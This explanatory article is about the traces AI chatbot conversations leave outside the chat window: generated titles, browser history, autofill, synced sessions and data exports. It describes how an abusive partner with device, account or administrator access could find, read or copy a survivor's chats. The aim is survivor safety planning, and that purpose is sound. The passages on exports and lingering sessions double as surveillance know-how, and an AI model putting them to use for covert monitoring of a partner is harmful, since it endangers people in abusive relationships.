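# Traces of AI chatbot conversations outside the chat window, and what an abusive partner could see

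## Where does a chatbot conversation leave traces, and who might come across them?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on remote servers, and people use them through a phone app or web browser. A conversation passes through several devices and accounts and leaves traces along the way. A trace is any record or display outside the open chat that reveals all or part of a conversation, such as a title in a list, a line in the browser history, an email about a new sign-in or a copy on a second device.

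Most people find these traces useful because they let someone start a chat on a phone and finish it on a laptop. But if a person's partner watches what she does, the traces can also reveal that she asked for advice and what she asked.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on her phone whether it is normal that her husband checks her messages. He knows her passcode, manages the family group through which the household shares apps and subscriptions, and shares a tablet with her. Whether he comes across her question depends on where copies of it are stored and which ones he can open.

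### The route of one message

On many phones, the keyboard software learns from what people type, so an unusual word or name from a chatbot conversation may later appear as a suggestion. A chatbot app puts an icon on the phone and an entry in the list of installed programs, and it may keep recent chats on the device so that they open quickly. A browser records the address and title of the page and the time of the visit. If the user has turned on sync, the browser automatically copies that record to every other device signed in to the same account.

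The operating system, the software that runs the phone, sits underneath both. It logs how long each app was open, displays notifications, and makes backups that can copy app data off the phone.

The phone then encrypts the message and sends it over the home Wi-Fi or the mobile network. Encryption hides her words from whoever runs the network, but usually not the name of the service, so a home router may record that some device in the house contacted a chatbot.

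The message joins the rest of the conversation on the provider's servers. A language model does not retain earlier turns by itself, so the service has to send them again with each new message. *From needs assessment to usability testing* (Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for AinoAid, a chatbot that a European research project built for survivors of domestic violence. The system searches a database of expert-written texts, adds instructions about tone, and gives the model the new message, the chat history and the retrieved passages. If a separate program detects a sign of danger, the system attaches a card with helpline numbers. The AinoAid team also uses software to remove personal details from the chats it stores.

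General-purpose chatbots offer user accounts partly so that people can find their old chats again. The provider therefore ordinarily holds the fullest copy, with every question and reply stored under the user's account. Each chat has a short title, usually generated by the service from the first messages. The National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US advocacy organisation, warns survivors in *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* (2025) that most AI tools store what people tell them and sometimes share it.

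The reply returns along the same path and appears on her phone. It can also be read on any other device signed in to the same chatbot account, including the shared tablet if she is still signed in there. If she leaves the app before the reply is ready, a notification about it may appear on the lock screen.

The chatbot account is usually linked to other accounts. The email address she signed up with receives confirmations, security alerts and, if she pays, receipts. Her Apple or Google account keeps a history of the apps she has downloaded and may hold the phone's backup. If she used that account to sign in to the chatbot, it also lists the chatbot among its linked services. She may also have connected other services to the chatbot, such as a calendar it can read, or sent someone a link to the chat.

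Some of these traces reveal much more than others. An app icon, a receipt or a router entry shows only that she used a chatbot. A conversation title, such as "Husband checking phone messages", also shows what the conversation was about. Anyone who opens the chat itself or a complete copy of it can read all of her questions and the replies.

For many people, visible signs that they use a chatbot are fairly harmless, because chatbots also help with recipes and homework, and the icon looks the same whatever the topic. But the topic alone can reveal almost as much as the full text. A husband who reads that title hardly needs to read the conversation to work out that his wife has begun to question what he does.

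### Why people in controlling relationships ask chatbots

Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, restriction and intimidation by which one partner dominates the other. Mielismäki and Husso (2025), in *Ethical Implications of AI-Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support*, draw on the work of Evan Stark, who did much to establish the term. They describe abusers who distort their partners' sense of reality and wear down their autonomy, and stress that domestic violence is typically a continuing process. Looking at a wife's messages once may be only an intrusion, but it becomes part of a pattern when her husband does it every evening and wants an explanation for each name.

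Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts and other digital tools to monitor, harass or control someone. It can continue after a separation because former partners may still share accounts. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) compiled 28 means of such abuse from earlier research. The list includes spyware and GPS trackers, as well as things many households already have, such as a shared cloud account, a shared phone plan or a router. They also cite studies in which more than 85% of US domestic violence practitioners had worked with clients who experienced technology-facilitated abuse.

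A person in this position may have few people to ask. *I really just leaned on my community for support* (Gupta, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nine survivors of technology-facilitated abuse about looking for help. It describes survivors who struggled to recognise what was happening as abuse, felt stigma about raising it, and were not believed when they did. Abusers could also retaliate, or control the friends and relatives a survivor might have turned to.

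A chatbot avoids several of these obstacles. *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (Lombard, Butterby and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews and focus groups with 65 survivors in seven countries. Participants liked the anonymity, expected less judgement than from a person, and saw the value of a tool that a woman can use at home if her partner will not let her leave. One Finnish participant contrasted a chatbot with the family counselling clinic, where the answer might be "Nonsense, try to get along".

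Mielismäki and Husso, whose 25 Finnish interviewees also include professionals, found particular hope for chatbots in the early phase, when a person doubts whether her situation is serious enough to trouble anyone with. (The two studies belong to one European project and quote the same woman, so they are not fully independent.) One interviewee also avoided official help because a mother might lose her children if she disclosed abuse. She would confide in a church deacon but not in the authorities, who "always document and save everything". An ordinary chatbot account also saves a good deal, in places a partner may find easier to reach than a social worker's files, even though a chatbot looks like a way to avoid leaving a record.

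Attitudes elsewhere are similar. Vogt and colleagues interviewed 80 survivors in five European countries. Most had little experience of chatbots but welcomed the idea of one for domestic violence. For *Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors*, Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026) spoke to 36 people in Hong Kong, 14 of whom had been abused by a partner. Participants valued easy access and feedback without judgement but had doubts about empathy and accuracy.

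But these are mostly opinions about a tool that researchers described or demonstrated, and there is less evidence of what people actually do. Holden (2026), in *Are AI Tools Safe for Survivors?*, cites a nationwide survey of 645 people, including 259 survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four used AI chatbots to help process their experiences. That figure is second-hand and not specific to partner abuse. eWEEK's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) describes callers who tell UK support services that ChatGPT referred them. This is actual use, but again in a different setting. A Princeton thesis, *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026), is more relevant. It describes domestic violence survivors who are beginning to turn to chatbots for emotional support and legal advice.

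Others see a chatbot's answers without looking for them because, as Prakash and colleagues point out, search engines now show them AI-written text. So some people in abusive relationships very probably ask chatbots for advice, but nobody knows how many. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 studies, notes that little is known about the current use of these tools in the field.

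A person also can't count on the chatbot to bring up safety. When Prakash and colleagues asked four chatbots about technology-facilitated abuse, 60% of the answers left out critical safety warnings. The two general-purpose models they tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Who looks, and by what means

Some of the women Lombard and colleagues interviewed worried about hacking, and others about partners who take the phone away or monitor it. An older study, *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), suggests that the second worry deserves more attention. The researchers spoke to 89 people at five support centres in New York City. Thirty-nine were survivors, all women aged 18 to 65, who took part in 11 focus groups. All but one said they no longer lived with the abuser. The other 50 were case managers, social workers, legal staff and police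 officers who worked with survivors.

Most of the attacks participants described required no advanced skill, although they feared sophisticated hacking. The perpetrator was often what Freed and colleagues call a UI-bound (user interface-bound) adversary, an abuser who uses only the ordinary screens and menus of a device or account they can get into. The abuser may have guessed the password or forced the victim to reveal it. Once in, the abuser needs no forensic tools to see what the victim would see.

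Participants reported several ways abusers gain access. Twenty-eight described victims who had shared passwords as a token of trust while the relationship was still good. Twenty-seven spoke of abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan, and 20 of abusers who had paid for her devices. At least 16 said an abuser had gone through a device when its owner was not looking. Fifteen reported suspicions of spyware, with three confirmed cases.

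These numbers count people who raised a subject, many of them professionals talking about clients, so they are not rates. Freed and colleagues give no overall share for UI-bound abuse. Spyware may have been more common than the three confirmed cases suggest, because hardly anyone had the means to check for it. The sample consists of women who had reached a support centre in one city, most of them after leaving a male partner.

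One survivor had kept a journal on her phone about the altercations at home. Her partner told her that the phone needed an update, forced her to reveal the password and deleted the journal. The study predates today's chatbots, but it is still relevant because a chatbot's list of past conversations is in a similarly ordinary menu.

What an abuser can see depends on which screens he can reach. The table lists five kinds of access, and one person may well have several.

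| Kind of access | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Glance access | Seeing a screen, lock screen or watch without unlocking anything | Her phone lights up on the kitchen table and he reads the notification |
| Device access | Being able to unlock and use her phone, tablet or computer | He learned her passcode when he used her phone for directions in the car |
| Account access | Being signed in, or able to sign in, to the chatbot account or to the email, Apple, Google or Microsoft account behind it | The old family laptop still opens her email |
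| Administrator access | Paying for, owning or managing the phone plan, subscription, family group or home network | The phone bill for the whole household comes to him |
| Technical access | Using monitoring software or forensic tools to read what ordinary menus do not show | A monitoring app made for parents runs on her phone |

Only technical access lets an abuser see more than the ordinary screens show. In a shared home, the other kinds of access often overlap. For example, someone who picks up an unlocked phone can usually open the email and the chatbot app without another password.

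The husband in the example has device access through the passcode and administrator access through the family group. Like anyone else in the house, he may also see a notification. The tablet gives him account access only if she has signed in on it, either to the chatbot or to an account connected to it, and people forget where they have signed in. Nothing suggests that he has installed monitoring software. When she sends her question, she doesn't know which of these routes, if any, will lead him to it.

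## What do conversation titles, browser history and autofill reveal?

Within seconds of her question, a new entry appears in the chatbot's list of past conversations. She didn't write its title and may not notice it while she reads the reply. If her husband opens the app the next day, he will probably see that title first.

### How a chat gets its title

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish little about how their services title conversations, but the basic method is simple. *Title Generation*, a help page for a smaller chat app called Agora, describes one version. A conversation starts as "New Chat". After the model answers the first message, the app sends a separate, much smaller request for a short title based on the message and the answer, then saves the title and shows it in the list. Agora does this once per conversation.

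If a chat has no name, ChatGPT seems to give it one based on the first prompt or prompts, according to an old answer in the thread *Names of Past Chats Generated as Summaries?* on OpenAI's user forum. Microsoft has said that Copilot in its Microsoft 365 office suite gives each chat a title that reflects what it "seemed to be about". Claude and Gemini generate titles too.

A conversation title can contain words the user never typed if it is based on the answer as well as the question. For example, a woman might ask whether it is normal that her husband checks her messages. If the chatbot replies that regular checking can be part of coercive control, the title could be "Coercive control in marriage".

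The messages and titles below are invented, but they are the kind of thing a person might type and a service might produce.

| First message | Possible title |
|---|---|
| "My husband gets upset when I see my sister. How can I explain it to him better?" | Controlling husband and family isolation |
| "If the kids and I stayed at my mum's for a while, would I have to tell the school?" | Leaving home with children |
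| "He likes to look after my bank card. Is that normal?" | Signs of financial abuse |

A title of four or five words has to name a subject, so it leaves out the user's doubts and politeness. Treasure AI's *Chat auto titling* gives harmless examples from a business data tool, where a question about the row count of a table becomes "Pageviews table analysis". When the chat is about a marriage, the same shortening can make a worry look like an accusation. The woman in the second row asked only about school, but her husband would read in the title that she is planning to leave.

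Some titles will be much vaguer than these. The second message could also be titled "School question", and she can't tell in advance how specific a title will be.

She can usually change the title afterwards. ChatGPT has a rename option, and Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* describes one for Claude on the web and in both phone apps. Gemini has one too, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says people with personal accounts can use it only while the Keep Activity setting is on.

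Whether users can rename Copilot chats depends on the version. Microsoft lists "Rename" beside each chat for people who sign in with a Microsoft 365 account. For the consumer Copilot, Microsoft explains how to delete and share conversations but doesn't mention renaming them. In ReynerC's (2024) forum thread, *Option to Delete Conversations is Missing in New Copilot Update (Not History)*, another user complained that the rename option had gone, though Microsoft may have restored it since.

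A new name may not be permanent in ChatGPT either. In the forum post *Dynamic chat renaming makes ChatGPT Projects unreliable for serious long-term professional work*, apparently from August 2026, a user who numbers their chats complains that ChatGPT may replace chosen titles with generated ones. The user found no way to lock a title. This is one person's account, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If it is right, a chat the woman renamed "Lasagne" could get a title that names her husband again, so she would be wise to check the list later.

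The same uncertainty affects another precaution, opening with a question about dinner before turning to the real subject. The title would stay about dinner in an app that writes it once, from the first exchange, but it might change in ChatGPT.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a stronger option, locked chats, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. These chats stay in the account but no longer appear in the regular history, among pinned chats or in search. The user opens them with a four-digit PIN or the device's own authentication. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) had found text in an earlier version of the app saying that both title and content would be hidden. A partner who has added his own fingerprint to the user's phone, or who can guess the PIN, may still get past the lock.

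### Where else the title appears

Chat titles are most visible in the sidebar, the list of chats beside the conversation. Copilot's website and desktop apps show the sidebar by default on the left of the screen, and Microsoft keeps conversations for 18 months. If the woman asks Copilot for a recipe on the family laptop, anyone who looks over her shoulder may see the title of last week's chat.

Claude shows the name of the open conversation at the top of the screen, as Anthropic notes in *How can I delete or rename a conversation?* ChatGPT doesn't always do so, according to a complaint by federico_brumat, *Show the current conversation title persistently in the chat header*. On Android phones, the ChatGPT sidebar shows at most eight recent conversations.

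A chat that has dropped off that short list is still easy to find. OpenAI's *How do I search my chat history in ChatGPT?* explains that the search box looks for exact matches in titles and conversations, and that new chats usually become searchable within minutes. Search also finds archived chats, which the sidebar leaves out, but not deleted ones.

The chat renamed "Lasagne" will still come up in a search for "husband", because the word is in the conversation. Gemini users can also ask it to summarise their past chats on a given topic. Renaming therefore protects her from someone who glances at the list, but it hardly protects her from someone who has the app open and time to look.

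If she uses the chatbot's website instead of the app, the conversation title may also appear in her browser. Browsers show a web page's title on its tab, and MDN's *Document: title property*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a site can change the title while the page is open. A chatbot's website can therefore show the conversation title there or keep the same general name on every tab.

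| Service | Does the browser tab show the conversation title? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Very probably |
| Claude | Probably |
| Gemini | Not by default in early 2026 |
| Copilot | Unclear |

The evidence for this table is mostly informal. For ChatGPT, it is a forum thread, *Request for an Option to Prevent Dynamic Tab Title Changes in ChatGPT*, in which someone apparently from OpenAI's support staff confirms that the tab title may change with the conversation and that users can't prevent this. Claude has generally shown the conversation's name in the tab, but this is known only from everyday use, as Anthropic's help pages on renaming don't cover it.

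Gemini is better documented, because some users dislike its generic tab titles. Kevin writes in the blog post *TL;DR Use Gemini / Chromium Browser?* that every Gemini tab had the same title, even though the sidebar showed a generated title for each chat. He wrote a browser extension to copy those titles to the tabs. Te55eract (2025), in *Gemini – Dynamic Tab Title*, offers a small script for the same purpose, updated in February 2026. Tools like these remove the protection of a generic title by showing the chat's title in the tab. For Copilot, it is safer to assume that the title may show.

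The text on a browser tab is the page title, which the browser saves in its history. *Advancing Web Browser Forensics* (Chand, Sharma and Kabir, 2024), a study of the tools that investigators use on browsers, describes this record. The address of a saved chat normally contains a long code and no words about the subject, but the title can reveal it. If the tab reads "Gemini", the history shows that someone used Gemini at 11.40 on Tuesday night, whereas a tab that reads "Husband checking phone messages" also puts the subject of the chat in the history.

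Browser history normally doesn't include the conversation itself. *Forensic Analysis of ChatGPT for Mobile Devices*, from Dakota State University, describes a 2023 test in which one person used ChatGPT in Safari on an iPhone and in Chrome on a Samsung phone, then searched both phones with professional forensic software. Safari's history had ChatGPT's address, with times that matched the test conversations, but the software found no conversation text in either browser. The test covered only two phones, and ChatGPT's website has changed a great deal since. Even so, the woman's husband could see more by opening ChatGPT's sidebar than the software recovered from the browsers.

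An abusive partner may also be able to open the chat from the browser history, because each entry is a link that works if the browser is still signed in to the chatbot. Otherwise, the link leads to a sign-in page, and the partner sees only the title.

The title in the browser history doesn't always match the one in the sidebar. Browsers differ in how they handle a title that changes while the page is open, so a new chat may first appear in the history as "ChatGPT" and get its full title when she returns to it. If she renames a chat, the sidebar changes immediately, but the browser may keep the old title in its history at least until she opens that page again.

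A bookmark normally keeps the name it had when she saved it, whatever happens to the chat later. Browsers also list recently closed tabs by title, which is easy to forget. On a phone, the screen for switching between tabs usually shows a small picture of each page, and part of a reply may be legible. The Dakota State test found such thumbnails of ChatGPT's website on the Samsung phone.

The chatbot's phone app avoids most of this, because conversations in the app don't appear in the browser's history. But the app puts an icon on the phone, and its sidebar lists the same conversation titles.

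When someone types a question into a search engine, the question usually becomes both the title of the results page and part of its address. A woman who searches for "is it abuse if he reads my texts" and reads the AI-written answer at the top of the page has put her exact words into her browser history. The same can happen when a browser shortcut or extension passes a question to a chatbot inside a web address.

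### Four kinds of autofill

"Autofill" refers to several features that store different things in different places. Address-bar suggestions come mostly from the browser's history, bookmarks and earlier searches. Saved form entries are details, such as names and addresses, that someone has typed into web forms. Saved passwords are in a password manager. A phone's keyboard suggests words it has learned from earlier typing.

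Address-bar suggestions are the most likely of the four to expose her chatbot use by accident, because they appear without anyone looking for them. If her husband starts typing "cheap flights" on the shared laptop, the browser may suggest ChatGPT after two letters. Many browsers also match words in page titles, so typing "phone bill" could bring up a conversation titled "Husband checking phone messages". The suggestions can include a title, or a whole question if she typed it into the address bar, but not text from the chat box.

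That second possibility is more of a concern in browsers with a built-in chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Browsing the web with ChatGPT Atlas* describes suggestions below the address bar that include previous search terms. Someone who thinks of the whole browser as a chatbot may not notice which box she is typing in.

Saved form entries rarely contain any of the conversation. Browsers generally store what people type into single-line fields such as "name" or "email", and a chat box is normally a larger text area that this feature leaves out. Her email address can be saved, however, because she types it into an ordinary field when she signs up. On the Samsung phone, the Dakota State test found the sign-in email in the database where Chrome keeps form data, but no conversation text. The browser may suggest a saved email address on the sign-in page, which could reveal an account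 that her husband didn't know about.

A saved password entry for a chatbot shows the name of the service and usually the username, so by itself it reveals only that the person has an account. But many password managers will fill in the password for anyone who can unlock the device, so a husband who knows his wife's passcode could sign in and open every chat in the account. People who sign in to the chatbot through Google or Apple may have no separate password for it, and access to their chats then depends on who can get into their Google or Apple account.

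Unlike the other three, the keyboard is not part of the browser. It works in every app and normally learns from what people type in any text box, including a chatbot's, except password fields. Android lets an app ask the keyboard not to learn from a particular box, and Chrome makes this request in its private windows, but the keyboard's maker decides whether to comply.

The keyboard stores fragments of what she types, including unusual names and perhaps two or three words that she often types together. If she writes to a chatbot about a refuge called Rosewood, "Rosewood" may later appear as a suggestion when her husband borrows the phone to text his brother. He couldn't tell from this that she had used a chatbot, because the suggestion doesn't show where she typed the word. A common word like "husband" reveals nothing. The risk comes mostly from the names of lawyers, places and organisations,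 though it is hard to say how often such suggestions expose anyone.

Some keyboards also keep a list of recently copied text. This can reveal much more than a suggested word, because someone who copies a chatbot's reply to send to a friend may leave a whole paragraph there. The list often clears itself after a while, but not on every device.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that some paying users would see suggestions on the ChatGPT home page based on their conversation history and connected tools. These appear before anyone opens a chat, and one based on a conversation about separation could reveal that subject even if the conversation's title is harmless.

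### Private browsing and clearing the history

Browsers have a private mode, called Incognito in Chrome and InPrivate in Edge. Pages opened in this mode aren't saved in the ordinary history, so they don't appear in address-bar suggestions, and form entries aren't saved. When the last private window closes, the browser deletes that session's cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to websites.

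myPlan, a safety-planning app for people in abusive relationships, warns that controlling partners often check browsing, search and download histories. It recommends using private mode to visit its own site, but describes a device the partner can't access as safest.

Private mode is less useful for a chatbot than for an ordinary website because much of the record is stored outside the browser. If the woman opens a private window and signs in to ChatGPT as usual, the browser keeps no record of the visit, but the provider still stores the conversation, and its title appears in her sidebar. If the shared tablet is signed in to the same account, the title appears there too, and her husband can open the conversation and read all of it.

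If she uses a chatbot without signing in, the chat won't appear in an account's chat list, but some traces remain. Bookmarks and downloads that she saves from a private window stay on the device after the window closes, and the home router can still record a connection to the service. On a phone, private tabs often stay open until she closes them, so someone who picks up the unlocked phone may find the conversation. Private mode also does not protect against monitoring software.

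Incognito mode doesn't cover every way of reaching a chatbot. Google has built Gemini into Chrome as a panel beside the page, but the panel doesn't work in Incognito windows. Anyone who uses it is in an ordinary window, signed in to Chrome.

She can remove a single entry from the existing history or clear all of it. Removing one entry deletes that page and usually the address-bar suggestion that came from it. The rest of the history stays, so nothing looks odd. But a single conversation can leave several entries, such as the chatbot's home page, the sign-in page, the chat itself and the search that led her there. If she removes only the entry with the revealing title, the others still show that she used a chatbot, and a bookmark still has its own copy of the title.

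Clearing the whole browser history removes entries that selective deletion would miss, but it also removes months of unrelated browsing, and a suddenly empty history can raise suspicion. Depending on the options selected, the browser may also delete cookies and sign the household out of other websites, which somebody will notice. Saved form entries and passwords may be deleted too, but these are often separate options that may not be selected by default. If the browser syncs its history with other devices, the history may be deleted there as well.

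Neither method deletes the chat from her account. Deleting a chat from the sidebar doesn't remove the browser's history entry either, so the old title can stay there. Even in Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, chats and browser data are separate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* explains that deleting all chats doesn't delete cookies or "browser memories", which are details Atlas keeps from browsing.

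Some data may survive on the device even after she clears the browser. Chand and colleagues report that forensic tools could recover part of it. Fortuna, a digital forensics practitioner, describes leftover fragments from the chatbots built into Edge and Chrome, but this is one person's account on a blog. Recovering this data takes technical access.

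## What can someone signed in to the same account see or copy from another device?

If the shared tablet is still signed in to her chatbot account, its conversation list can include one she started on her phone ten minutes ago.

### How a chat reaches the tablet

Her phone and the tablet both read the chat from the provider's server, not from each other. When someone signs in, the server gives that app or browser a token, a long string of characters that the device keeps and sends with every later request. The sign-in stays valid until someone ends it or it expires, a period called a session.

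When the tablet's app next refreshes its list of conversations, it sends its own token and receives the current titles. If someone taps a title, the server sends the whole conversation.

The tablet therefore doesn't have to be near her or switched on while she writes. It can load everything when somebody turns it on a week later. Her husband could rename or delete a chat on the tablet, and the change would show up on her phone. If he only reads the conversation, it looks the same as before.

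A computer in another home can also stay signed in. In the forum thread *Cannot log out from all devices*, a ChatGPT user says they once signed in on an ex-partner's laptop. ChatGPT had no button at the time for ending sessions on other devices, though a follow-up in the thread reports that changing the password ended them. A laptop left signed in shows every later conversation in the account's history, as well as the chats from the day of the sign-in.

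### How long a sign-in lasts

Waiting for the session to expire rarely helps. A session on Claude's website lasts 28 days, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, but using the site restarts the 28 days. A laptop on which someone opens Claude every other week could stay signed in for years.

Gemini normally uses a Google account, which stays signed in until the user signs out. Copilot similarly depends on the user's Microsoft account. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* gives no session length, so it is safer to assume that an old device is still signed in.

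The account holder can check for other sign-ins in ChatGPT's security settings, which list active sessions and may show the device or browser, approximate location and sign-in time for each. The list leaves out sessions that have ended, so if someone signed in on Monday evening, read for an hour and signed out, it would not show that session on Tuesday.

Claude's list is similar but also shows when a session was last used or changed, according to Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*. Google's list goes back further. It includes devices used in the last few weeks and labels those that have since signed out, according to Google's *See devices with account access*. Its times can mislead, because a device that syncs in the background may appear to have been in use when nobody touched it.

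These lists make a stranger's access easier to spot than a husband's. If he uses the family tablet, the entry shows a device she recognises in the town where she lives. If he reads her chats on her own phone, he is using her session, so no new entry appears. The lists are most useful for finding a device she had forgotten, such as a laptop from an old job.

Anyone signed in to the account can also open the same list and see her other devices. If she goes to stay with her sister in another city and signs in there, the new entry may show roughly where she is. The services usually estimate this location from the internet connection, and it can be far off, but the name of the right city might be enough for a partner to find her.

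### Ending the other sessions

Changing a ChatGPT account's password ends all current sessions within 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT's "Log out all" button also ends sessions on other devices within 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* The button doesn't change the password, so a partner who knows it can sign in again.

If she signs in to ChatGPT with Google or Microsoft, the password to change is the one for that account. People sign in to Claude through Google or a link that Anthropic emails them. She can log out all devices at once from Claude's website, but not from the phone apps. But if her husband can open her email, he can request a new link and be back in the account a minute later, so securing the email account is more important.

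Changing a Google password doesn't sign out every device either. The exceptions are devices she uses to verify sign-ins, some devices with third-party apps that have access to the account, and home devices she has given access. If she has been using the shared tablet to verify sign-ins, it may stay signed in, and she would have to sign it out separately.

Any of these steps will probably be visible to the other person. The next time her husband opens the app on the tablet, he will find a sign-in page instead of her chats, and he may ask why.

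### Does a new sign-in send an alert?

If her husband isn't signed in yet, his first attempt may alert her. Google's *Respond to security alerts* explains that when someone signs in on a new device, Google sends an alert by phone or email with the device type, time and location.

ChatGPT is less consistent. OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* explains that a sign-in from an unfamiliar device may require a six-digit code sent by email, or approval through a notification in the ChatGPT phone app. Either would warn her if she saw it, but a husband holding her unlocked phone can read the code or tap the approval himself. According to OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert*, the company may also send a warning about suspicious activity, such as more simultaneous logins than usual, though it describes these warnings as often only cautionary.

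In April 2026, OpenAI launched an optional setting that includes regular emails about logins. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) presents it as protection for people at increased risk of digital attacks, such as journalists, elected officials and political dissidents. It doesn't mention people in abusive relationships, although parts of the setting would suit them. The setting also shortens sessions and replaces passwords with physical security keys or passkeys (sign-in credentials kept on a device or in a password manager).

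It also turns off sign-in codes and account recovery by email, so a partner who reads her inbox can no longer use it to get into ChatGPT. But she could lose the account for good. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that support staff can't restore routine access for someone who has lost both the passkeys and the recovery keys. A passkey saved in a password manager that the couple share may also work for her husband, and he could find a sheet of recovery keys kept in a kitchen drawer.

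For Claude, an unexpected sign-in link by email works as an alert, because it means somebody entered her address. If the family laptop is already signed in to her Google account, signing in through Google may produce no warning, since Google has no new device to report.

Sign-in alerts can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a woman buys a second phone that her husband doesn't know about and signs in to her usual Google account on it. If he reads her email, he can learn from the alert that the phone exists. He can also respond that the activity wasn't his, and Google will then sign the account out on all other devices, according to its page *Protect your account if there's unfamiliar activity*.

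### What a shared browser account shows

Her husband may see some of her chat titles even if the tablet has never been signed in to the chatbot, because browsers have their own sync.

In Chrome, a person's bookmarks and saved passwords can appear on every device where she is signed in with the same Google account. Browsing history and open tabs have a separate switch, according to Google's *Get your bookmarks, passwords, and more on all your devices*. If that switch is on, the history on a tablet signed in to her account includes pages she opened on her phone, and another list shows the tabs she has open on other devices.

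A woman's abusive partner might pick up a tablet signed in to her Google account to look for a film, and find "Husband checking phone messages" among the tabs from her phone. If she also saved her ChatGPT password to that account in Chrome, the tablet's browser may offer to fill it in, and he could then read her full conversations.

He wouldn't need the saved password for Gemini. Google says that people can sign in to Chrome on a computer through Gmail, and that signing in to Chrome also signs them in to Google's other web services. A woman who only meant to check her email on the family laptop may therefore leave its browser able to open her Gemini chats. The chats can also appear on Google's My Activity page, where he may still find them after she closes the Gemini tab.

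Google may also use synced history to personalise its other products if the person's activity settings allow this. Its example is a news story recommended in their feed. A recommended article about divorce could make a suspicious husband look further, even though it would prove nothing.

Safari and Edge can sync history, tabs and passwords in much the same way through an Apple or Microsoft account. This can expose one partner's data to the other when both use the same account. Apple's Family Sharing and Google's family groups normally give each adult a separate account, so managing the family group doesn't by itself let the husband see his wife's tabs. But if the couple put one Apple account on both phones years ago, perhaps to share apps, her Safari history may appear on his phone without his looking for it.

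The tablet may have up to three sign-ins to check: the chatbot's app, the chatbot's website and the browser itself. Signing out of one may leave the others open. If she signs out of Chrome on the tablet, Chrome removes the tablet's copy of the information kept in her Google account.

Chrome also has an optional passphrase. If she sets one, Chrome syncs only the history of addresses typed into the address bar. Most chats would then not appear in the tablet's list, because people usually open them by clicking. But Chrome asks for the passphrase on every device already signed in, so the request on the tablet would show that she had changed something.

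### Copying everything at once

Someone signed in to her account can read her chats one by one. They are also collected in one file in a data export, a downloadable copy of the account's data that the service makes on request. Providers offer exports so that people can keep their own records, and data protection law in many countries gives people a right to such a copy. A partner who expects to lose access soon, perhaps because she is about to move out, could use an export to keep a copy of her conversations.

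OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways to export data from ChatGPT. One is in the settings, where someone signed in to a personal account can request an export. OpenAI sends an email or text message with a link when the file is ready, which can take up to seven days. The link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the account that made the request, so forwarding the message to another address isn't enough to get the file.

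The second route is OpenAI's Privacy Portal, a separate website for data requests. OpenAI also directs people there if they can't sign in to ChatGPT, and they may have to prove that the account is theirs. The expiry date depends on the message OpenAI sends for that request. OpenAI tells people to make sure they have access to the account's email inbox or phone number before they begin, so control of that inbox or phone may matter more on this route than the ChatGPT password.

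Either way, the result is a compressed folder. An export from the settings contains the chat history, other account data and a viewer that opens in an ordinary browser. The viewer can search the exported conversations, so a harmless title gives little protection there either. Older exports have a simpler page with the chat history. Another file covers the links she has shared and includes the titles of those conversations, as OpenAI's *Data Export* confirms.

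An export doesn't include chats she had already deleted, and OpenAI warns that exporting can't restore them. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the new locked chats, but they remain in the account, so it is safer to assume that an export includes them.

The other three services differ mainly in how the file arrives.

| Service | Delivery | How long the link works | What the owner may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
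| ChatGPT, from settings | Link by email or text message, within 7 days | 24 hours, with the same account signed in | The message |
| Claude | Link by email, after a short delay | 24 hours, with the account signed in, and perhaps only once | The email, or a link that no longer works |
| Gemini | Link by email, or a file placed in cloud storage, usually the same day | About 7 days, up to five downloads | A security alert, an email and an entry in the account's security activity |
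| Copilot | Direct download from the privacy dashboard | No link | Possibly nothing except the file |

Claude's export contains conversations, account details and any voice recordings she has shared with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* says the export leaves out the original files she uploaded, so a photo of a lawyer's letter would be missing, but her questions about the letter would be included. Individual users can request an export only on the web or in the desktop app.

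The primary owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can export the whole organisation's conversations, according to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*. If a husband runs the family business and his wife uses its Claude account, he may be able to copy her chats without touching her devices.

Gemini chats are exported through Google Takeout, which covers most Google products. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains that the chats are in the "My Activity" category. The "Gemini" category holds only her Gems, the customised versions of the chatbot. The chats arrive as a web page that any browser can open, according to the University of Michigan's *Google* help page on exporting them. A Takeout archive may also contain her emails, calendar and photos, because Google selects most products by default.

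Someone can also schedule Takeout to export a new archive every two months for a year, and Google can deliver it to Dropbox, OneDrive or Box as well as to its own Drive. If her husband had set this up in her account, later archives could include conversations she had afterwards. Google would email her each time an archive was ready, but she might mistake the emails for routine ones.

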